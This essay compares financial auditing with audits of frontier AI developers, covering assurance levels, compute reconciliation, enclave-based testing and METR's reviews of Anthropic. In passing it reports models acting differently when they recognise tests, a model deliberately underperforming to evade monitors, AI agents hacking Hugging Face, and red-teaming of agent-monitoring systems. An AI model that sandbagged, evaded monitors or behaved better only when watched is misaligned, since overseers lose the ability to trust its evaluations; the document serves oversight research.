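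A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a bank balance stays the same when an auditor checks it. Developers now routinely report signs of this recognition. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of test awareness and reasoning about being graded "significant, and not always verbalized". Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI lists test awareness as a limitation of its results on how well GPT-6 Astra keeps to its instructions and permissions.

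An auditor who reads only what a model writes may miss most signs of evaluation awareness. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for these signs in the model's internal activity. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, 6.5% of the model's turns in conversation showed awareness only in its internal activity, while 1.1% showed it in the text. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear.

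It is harder to tell how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in tests of Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with misuse. The model might therefore be somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. But Anthropic, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse. If so, the same suspicion would help it spot real attempts.

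OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors, so the finding doesn't show that the model tends to do this on its own. Even so, it makes failing a test of a dangerous skill weaker evidence that a model lacks that skill.

Financial auditors classify misstatements as error or fraud. Neither category fits very well when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. The developer could run the test competently, record it accurately and publish it honestly, and the result could still mislead readers. Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem when they watch employees at work, since employees may be more careful while being watched.

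### What an auditor can rerun

An AI auditor with access to the model has one advantage over a financial auditor. It can repeat the developer's test, then try new questions that the developer has never seen, for as long as the budget lasts. The manufacturer's auditor can examine only transactions that have already happened, and has to rely on documents and people's memories because a sale from last March cannot be repeated.

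After the Hugging Face incident, METR asked that future investigators be able to run every model involved, reproduce its behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, The Decoder reported. For an even more thorough investigation, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see how they had affected the model's behaviour. Financial auditors have no equivalent test, since they cannot rerun a company's year with a customer removed.

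Rerunning a test gives the auditor good evidence about the model but poor evidence of the company's past conduct. It cannot show who knew about a failed test before release, or whether the developer ran ten tests and reported one. The model's answers also vary from run to run, so a small difference from the published score may be due to chance. The auditor needs the version and settings used in the original test, and usually has to get them from the developer. If the developer supplies a different version, the results will describe that version, however many times the auditor repeats the test.

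## Levels of assurance for AI, and evidence the developer cannot alter

Because AI auditors depend on developers for much of their evidence, researchers have proposed grading AI audits by what the auditor could have missed. They are also looking for technical substitutes for the confirmation a financial auditor gets directly from a bank.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels grade the audit rather than the developer, so an auditor could conclude at a high assurance level that a company's safeguards are very poor.

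| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API (a connection for sending a model questions), with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; written representations | Private tests for dangerous skills; brief attempts to get past the safeguards; interviews with key staff |
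| AAL-2, moderate assurance | At least several months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside the models; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; safety documents and past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the developer's tests; long attempts to get past the safeguards; checking that the audited model is the deployed one |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their weights; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them |
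| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus data centres and hardware, for several independently chosen teams | Hardware that proves what software it ran; logs that reveal tampering; taking sample chips apart; surprise inspections |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

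An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles the negative wording accountants use for limited assurance. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The auditor could miss undisclosed models, skills the system shows only under expert questioning, practices that differ from the company's documents, and anything the company deliberately hid. In some other fields, such a brief engagement would not qualify as an audit.

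At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's tests for dangerous capabilities and confirmed that the company followed its own rules before a release. Most of the evidence now comes from the auditor's own work, which should expose carelessness and any habit of publishing only the best results. But the auditor still assumes that the parts of the company it sampled resemble the rest and that nobody is deceiving it, so it could miss an undisclosed training run or a skilful, long-running fraud.

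An AAL-3 auditor might state that the developer carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. To deceive this auditor, the developer would probably need to corrupt the monitoring equipment, tamper with the hardware or get several parties to collude. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical reader would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

At AAL-4, the auditor might be able to tell whether a developer had obeyed limits on adapting its models for dangerous uses, even if the developer tried to cheat. The remaining risks are a completely new method of evasion and an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

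### Which levels cover fraud

AAL-1 and AAL-2 are mainly for finding errors, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 also address deliberate deception. Financial auditors give reasonable assurance against fraud as well as error, even though they rely heavily on samples, documents and interviews, much as an AAL-2 auditor would. They often miss fraud, so Brundage and colleagues seem right not to promise its detection at AAL-2.

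AAL-4 would go further than any financial audit. The PCAOB accepts that people who collude can mislead even a careful auditor, but an AAL-4 auditor would claim confidence in its conclusions even when well-funded and determined people try to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took this idea from arms control because auditors have no settled concept of "very high assurance". They think governments might eventually need this level of assurance to verify an agreement on AI between the US and China.

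In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if developers and funders invested heavily soon.

The pilots since then have not reached either level. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two in which outsiders worked inside a developer's offices. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face. These visitors saw more of the companies' internal workings than an AAL-1 auditor would, but stayed for less time than AAL-2 requires and examined only a small part of each company.

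Anthropic's chief executive has since committed to hosting outside assessors on an ongoing basis. This could provide the continuous access AAL-3 needs if the assessors can examine enough of the company. As of October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still described the scope of audits at AAL-2 and above as the broadest anyone had called for.

### Exclude deception or pay to look for it

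Based on the record of financial audits, Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors must either openly exclude some kinds of deception from the audit or get unusually deep access, test much harder and rely on strong penalties for misrepresentation.

An auditor who excludes deception from the scope of an audit could state that the conclusion holds only if the developer supplied the right model and complete records. That would be enough for a customer who mainly worries about careless testing, but of little use to a government that suspects the developer of hiding a model. Readers may also remember the favourable conclusion and forget the condition, which would recreate the expectations gap.

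Looking for deception costs more, takes up engineers' time and exposes trade secrets. Penalties matter because some lies will get past any test. An executive who could go to prison for signing a false list of training runs has a reason to refuse even when the auditor would probably never find out.

Under either approach, a developer might refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a stricter version, with the auditor rating the AI system itself from 1 to 4. If the auditor lacks enough access to judge even one part of the system's development, the whole system receives a 1. A system that the auditor can examine but that falls short of basic industry expectations receives a 2, so a developer could not improve the rating by hiding a bad result.

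### Repeating a sample of the tests

A financial auditor can redo the monthly comparison between the ledger and the bank statement. Similarly, an AAL-2 auditor would choose some of the developer's tests, rerun them and compare the results.

It matters which tests an auditor repeats. Suppose a developer publishes 200 results and has falsified four of them. An auditor who repeats 20 at random has a 65% chance of picking none of the four. Financial auditors deal with this by examining every large item. An AI auditor could likewise repeat every test that the decision to release the model depended on and a sample of the others.

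Auditors already know how to do this but often lack the access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators at OpenAI could not question the model involved in the incident. An auditor also has to trust the developer to supply a complete list of tests.

Even honest tests of the final model may miss a problem that appeared earlier. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a model may begin scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes Apollo's proposal that outsiders test copies of the model saved during training, read the training data and review how the developer responded to warning signs. The auditor could then ask whether the final model passes and also why an engineer removed a troubling result.

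### Checking that it is the same model

In a warehouse, an auditor can compare the serial number on a machine with the one on the invoice. The nearest equivalent for a model is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one of the model's weights will almost certainly change the hash. The auditor could compare the hash of the audited model with that of the model serving customers.

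This works only if the auditor can trust the program that reports the hash. If the developer's engineers run it, they could make it report the expected hash regardless of what code is on the servers.

An auditor without access to the servers can compare the two models' behaviour. Suppose the auditor prompts each model 1,000 times to name a colour, and the audited model outputs "blue" 700 times and the public one 640 times. If the models were identical, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Many such differences together can serve as a statistical fingerprint.

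Brundage and colleagues list this as a method for AAL-2 but say that researchers need to understand its limits better. It may reveal a large change to the weights, but there has been little research on whether it can reliably reveal a change to the model's instructions or safety filters. It can also raise false alarms, because companies sometimes switch to a version of a model that uses less computing power when their servers are busy. A dishonest developer might recognise the auditor's account and send the auditor's questions to the audited version, so the auditor should use accounts that the developer cannot trace.

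### Reconciling the computing power

Compute accounting means tracking how a developer uses its chips to check whether it has declared all of its activities. An auditor adds up the computing power used for every declared activity, then compares the total with a figure from a third party, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips. This method combines a financial auditor's test that the list of journal entries is complete with a bank confirmation.

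Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days. That gives it 43.2 million chip-hours, a chip-hour being one chip running for one hour. The cloud company tells the auditor directly that the chips were busy for 38 million of them. The developer's own list accounts for less:

| Activity | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 14.0 million |
| Second training run | 6.0 million |
| Small experiments | 5.5 million |
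| Answering users and staff | 9.0 million |
| **Total declared** | **34.5 million** |
| **Total metered by the cloud company** | **38.0 million** |
| **Difference** | **3.5 million** |

The auditor and the developer have agreed that any undisclosed training run of 0.5 million chip-hours or more would be material. The difference of 3.5 million chip-hours is enough for seven runs of that size. The developer explains that several runs crashed and had to be restarted, and its logs support this explanation for 2.6 million chip-hours. The remaining 0.9 million could contain a material run, so the auditor cannot yet say that there was none.

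The accuracy of the meter limits what the auditor can promise. If the cloud company's total could be wrong by 1%, or 380,000 chip-hours, the auditor could miss a run smaller than that.

Even if the totals matched exactly, the developer might have lied about what the chips were doing. It could hide a training run of 3.5 million chip-hours by claiming that answering users and staff took 12.5 million instead of 9 million. The auditor could compare that claim with the number of questions the model received, but the developer supplies that number too. The developer could also rent chips from a second company and never mention it, much as a dishonest finance director could leave out a bank account.

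Some serious deceptions use almost no computing power. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of switching off a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

They also consider compute accounting technically difficult. To check what the chips did, researchers are developing "proof of training", which would provide cryptographic evidence that a developer trained a model as it described. One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. These proofs still require too much computation to be practical at the scale of frontier AI.

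For now, the auditor has to trust the cloud company and its meters. A cloud company may want to protect a large customer, and it may have the same parent company as the developer, as Google Cloud and Google DeepMind do.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A developer could rewrite an ordinary log of training runs or incidents before the auditor arrives. In one kind of tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes the entry for 3 March, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. They could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, but the final hash would then differ from the copy the auditor took in April.

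Linking log entries this way is simple, but doing it across all of a developer's computers is much harder, and Brundage and colleagues reserve that for AAL-4. They also want mathematical proofs that the logging software works as intended.

Such a log shows that nobody has altered an entry, but the entry may have been false from the start. WorldCom's staff could have entered $771 million of false transfers in a tamper-evident ledger, and the ledger would have kept them unchanged. An auditor therefore still has to trust whatever creates the entries, and needs a way to find out whether anyone switched off the logging.

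### A test inside a sealed computer

When an outside tester sends questions to a developer's servers, the developer can read them and might use them to train its next model, deliberately or not. The tester could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but that requires the model's weights, which developers guard closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

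A secure enclave offers a way around this. It is a part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. When making the chip, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into it, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. A test then works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the software that the enclave will run.
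2. The enclave calculates a hash of its software, and the chip signs it. This signed report is called hardware attestation. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar process, in which the signing key cannot leave the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
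5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen.

Each side may also want to hide parts of its own code. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, allows this if the hidden code uses only approved operations that cannot send data out of the enclave.

In the summer of 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had previously processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions. AVERI graded the answers from its own test and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety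 score.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The 2026 trial made real progress by protecting a commercial model and secret questions. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

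AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Removing all of Google's proprietary code from the test would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict everything that ran. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly and confirm that its hash matched the published source code. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

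In theory, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to defeat an enclave. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the result, but in this trial Google supplied both the cloud and the model. AVERI knew about the unchecked code and accepted the arrangement. Most of the people who wrote up the trial work for Google or OpenMined, though they reported these weaknesses themselves.

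The enclave alone also does not show that Google supplied the same weights its customers use. An auditor would need matching attestation from the servers that answer customers to establish that. The trial ran on only one graphics chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to them.

### Visits without notice

A financial auditor may visit a warehouse unannounced so that managers cannot borrow stock for the day. AAL-4 similarly includes regular surprise inspections of data centres and short-notice interviews with staff. An inspector could count the chips and ask an engineer about that morning's work.

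Charnock and colleagues list unannounced visits as one option for outside assessors, but recommend a continuous presence. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power and banking. An assessor who is in the building every week may hear about a project that nobody would have mentioned in a scheduled interview.

An inspector's visit is weaker evidence about software than about inventory, because a developer could stop a training run or change a safety setting while the inspector waits to be let in. Inspectors would need logs and computing records to find out what had been running before they arrived, and they would have to trust those records.

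Developers also have a legitimate reason to restrict inspectors, who may see trade secrets unrelated to the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising inspectors and keeping them away from unrelated work. But these restrictions make it harder for inspectors to come across a project that the developer left off its list, which is why AAL-3 auditors would have authority to examine any area.

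Brundage and colleagues also propose paying employees who reveal unaccounted-for computing power or theft. Rewards could help where the technical checks fail, since somebody has to start an undisclosed run or relabel it as customer traffic. They seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud in US health care.

### Do auditors already have a standard for this?

Some in the assurance profession think AI auditors are reinventing what accountants already have. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, points to ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for giving assurance on subjects other than past financial results. The standard already provides for reasonable and limited assurance and requires auditors to be independent, competent and sceptical. Brown fears that new schemes will repeat this work and end up weaker.

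ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria, meaning something definite to check a claim against. For example, an auditor could check whether a hiring system selects men and women at rates that differ by no more than an agreed amount, but cannot give assurance that the system "is fair".

Brown's best evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the systems that recommend and moderate content. The European Commission modelled its audit rules on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the large accounting firms could check whether a platform had assessed its risks and followed its policies, but they were not ready to judge how its algorithms behaved because there were hardly any established criteria for that.

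This example also supports the case for something new, because Brown accepts that ISAE 3000 leaves three gaps for AI. The standard does not supply the technical criteria or explain how to judge systems whose answers vary from one run to the next, and few people have both assurance training and the necessary technical skill.

Brown likes ISAE 3000 because it sets principles instead of a checklist, but two auditors could then offer reasonable assurance on the same claim after seeing very different evidence. One might have used only an API, while the other had the weights and the training logs. Readers could tell from the AAL which kind of access the auditor had. An auditor could sensibly follow ISAE 3000 for the engagement and state the AAL for the depth of access, though neither supplies the missing criteria.

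Baseline standards for AI testing already exist, but they require much less. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It does not require access to a developer's code or training process, or to the people who built the model.

Both camps have an interest in the outcome. Brown's company, BABL AI, certifies AI auditors and lobbied the Commission to use ISAE 3000. The accounting firms would benefit from a standard they already know. On the other side, Brundage co-founded AVERI and writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it plans audit pilots and wants to develop a "gold standard" for frontier AI audits. AVERI's staff also helped write AEF-1. Its donors include an insurance business, AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier developers. It refuses cash from the developers themselves and took no payment for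 the Gemini trial, but it accepts free use of their models, including Google's.

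## What outside reviews of AI developers have certified

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In November it also published a much deeper assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR's conclusions do not all deserve the same confidence, because it read only a single document for one of the reviews but spent eleven weeks inside the company for the assessment.

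### Reviewing the company's own argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 causing a catastrophe by acting on their own. The evidence came from the company's documents, written answers and staff interviews. METR warned that its methods would not be reliable against a developer who tried to game the review, which in auditing terms leaves fraud out of the scope.

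In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. The next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

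METR accepted the conclusion anyway, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weak evidence about work inside a developer, because the public does not see that work.

Financial auditors can likewise approve a figure that the client supported poorly, if they find better evidence themselves. But when a client corrects its draft accounts, investors usually don't hear about the mistake. METR published its review of the original report alongside a second review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that people read the first. Anyone could therefore see that Anthropic had miscounted an answer.

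The second document, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the company had not published. METR had seen some of it through other projects but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, rests on the least evidence, because the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic could delete any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

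If a company can veto publication of a review, the reviews that do appear are less informative, even if it never uses the veto, because outsiders can't tell whether others were blocked. A company could commission ten reviews and block the three worst, and outsiders would see seven favourable reviews without knowing that the others exist. A listed company cannot do this with its annual audit, because it has to file the auditor's report.

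### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in mid-October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wanted outsiders to see the information and share their conclusions.

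METR sent staff to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

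*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic supplied. The list includes figures on the main stages of training and the computing power each used, test scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

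METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence is a score that combines the results of many benchmarks, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the combined score | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
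| The same score under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings as much progress as about 23 months did before. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. Most of the other assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

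METR did not reach this conclusion unanimously, and its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up had substantial uncertainty. An audit firm signs a single opinion and does not tell investors whether its partners disagreed. METR's readers learn more about the doubts than investors do, but get a much less definite answer.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. One reason for caution is that a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

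The test scores are more reliable, but METR got them from Anthropic. If Anthropic had misconfigured a test of an unreleased model, as OpenAI did with its health questions, the mistake could have carried over into METR's estimate. METR could compare records and ask researchers to explain them, but it could not rerun the tests because it did not have the models.

Anthropic also had reasons to either overstate or understate its progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also mean that the company had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. An auditor would want to test the scores for bias in both directions.

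### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its other November document, METR reviewed Anthropic's public statements from August. In its risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

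METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had not disclosed to the public how close to 2 its estimate was, or that the true figure might be higher.

The published sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but an accurate statement can still leave out something material. Suppose lenders want to know whether the manufacturer has at least $40 million in cash. The finance department's best estimate is $40.6 million, but the department notes that the true figure could plausibly be below $40 million. If the company tells its lenders only that it has more than $40 million, it has withheld the doubt they most need to know about.

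The omission mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR found the discrepancy by comparing the private report with the public one. An outside tester with access only to the models could not have found it this way, and METR could only because Anthropic handed over both versions. At WorldCom, the staff who kept two versions of the capital spending report did not volunteer the accurate one. To catch a less cooperative company, an auditor needs a way to find out that a second version exists.

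### Redactions and scope limitations

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted what METR described as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

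Redacting the published report is a different defect from a scope limitation. If the manufacturer forbids its auditor to write to the bank, the auditor does not know whether the money exists and may have to disclaim an opinion. Suppose instead that the auditor writes and receives a satisfactory reply, but the company removes the bank's name and the balance from the published report. The auditor has just as much reason to believe that the money exists, but investors can no longer check the auditor's reasoning.

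Anthropic's right to decline requests could also have created a scope limitation if the company had refused METR something important. METR did not ask for the untested models, so Anthropic is not responsible for their omission, but an auditor's choice to skip a test still weakens the conclusion.

Investors in listed companies never see most of the evidence either, since the auditor's files are confidential. But auditing standards set out what work the auditor must do, and PCAOB inspectors can read the files afterwards. No settled standard exists for measuring how fast a developer is accelerating, and no equivalent inspector checks METR's files. The redactions are therefore a bigger problem for METR's readers than the same secrecy would be for investors. According to Brinsa, METR said the redactions left people relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

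Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If its training methods have become much faster, a rival could use the details to catch up, leaving everyone less time to prepare for more powerful models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The details a rival would most want are often the best evidence of what is causing the acceleration, so a company could use the same reason to remove almost anything important.

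Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other material. That analysis bears on whether the acceleration will continue, which may matter more for safety than whether the current figure is 1.7 or 2.1. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress obtain the full version.

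Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a stricter standard six weeks before the assessment appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) said that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. She also argued that published evidence would make it easier to spot an evaluator who was too friendly to a developer. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face incident had come fairly close to this standard. The November assessment fell well short of it because most of its best evidence was missing.

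Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. The August report partly supports her view. Before testing even a numerical claim like "not yet by a factor of 2", an auditor would have to ask how Anthropic defined the speed of its research, what period the claim covered, and which of several indicators it referred to.

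### A test that makes no claim about the company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, avoided these difficulties in December by making a much narrower claim. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

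AISI reported the test conditions along with the result. The network was more secure than one AISI had used earlier, and it had no deliberately planted way in. But it had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and warned that the results did not show how the models would perform with the safeguards on, as they are in public use.

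GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. A model with a 78% success rate would pass all 12 runs only about 5% of the time (0.78^12). AISI's result therefore supports a success rate above roughly 78% on the test network under those conditions, but it doesn't establish a rate for other networks.

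In a test of dangerous abilities, a model's success is also stronger evidence than its failure. If OpenAI had mistakenly supplied a weaker version, the real model would be at least as dangerous as the test suggested. But a model may fail because the developer supplied the wrong version, the testers used it badly, or the model deliberately underperformed.

AISI did not have to decide whether OpenAI was honest or well run. That makes its result easier to trust but less useful to someone who wants to know whether the company's safeguards work or whether its system card is accurate. A reviewer can answer those questions only by examining the company and talking to its staff.

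### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about the alleged violations.

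Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

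The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator the company has invited in. The public does not know which rule OpenAI thinks the researchers broke, so it cannot judge whether they broke it or whether the rule was reasonable.

Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. This matters because evaluators can rarely tell from documents what has been left out, but an engineer can tell them about an unlisted training run or a test that colleagues repeated until it gave the result they wanted.

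Suppose ten employees know about an undisclosed training run, and each has a 5% chance of being interviewed by an auditor. If 80% of them would mention the run, the auditor has about a 34% chance of hearing about it. If employees are afraid and only 20% would mention it, the chance falls to about 10%. The auditor holds the same number of interviews in both cases and may describe them the same way in the report, but interviews that reveal no problems are much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong when employees are afraid.

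Developers need rules about confidential information, since an evaluator could leak it or lose it to hackers. They can reduce the conflict by agreeing with the evaluator in writing beforehand on what employees may disclose and to whom. Employees should not have to guess whether an honest answer will get them fired. The auditor should also choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager in the room.

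OpenAI's public work with METR continued after the dismissals. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its AI agents. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities. Such tests can continue even if OpenAI's employees have become less willing to talk.

### What each review could sign

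None of these reviewers claimed to be giving an audit opinion. The table compares their work with the access and testing that the AI Assurance Levels require, and with the standard wording of auditors' reports:

| Review | Nearest level | Audit wording it could not use |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Below AAL-1 | "Nothing came to our attention" |
| METR on the February risk report, May 2026 | AAL-1 at most | "Sufficient evidence" for the report's own argument |
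| METR on acceleration, November 2026 | AAL-1, with some of the records an AAL-2 auditor would see | "Reasonable assurance" |
| METR on the August risk report, November 2026 | The same | "Fairly, in all material respects" |
| AISI on two OpenAI models, December 2026 | None, because it tested models and not a company | Any opinion on OpenAI or its system card |

Jurkovic and colleagues read only the company's own report, so they were unlikely to see evidence against it. They therefore could not properly use even the negative wording of limited assurance, which says that nothing came to the reviewer's attention to suggest the report was materially misstated.

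The acceleration assessment is harder to assign to a level. METR saw computing records and unreleased models' scores, which is more access than AAL-1 involves, and spoke to staff who could explain them. But an AAL-2 auditor would also have repeated a sample of the tests and stayed longer than eleven weeks. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to support high confidence in any particular figure.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report most closely resembles a qualified opinion. METR agreed that the risks were low, with reservations about how Anthropic had described the acceleration and whether the company had already crossed its threshold. A financial auditor would have asked for a correction before publication and qualified the opinion only if the company refused, but METR's review came out more than two months after the report.

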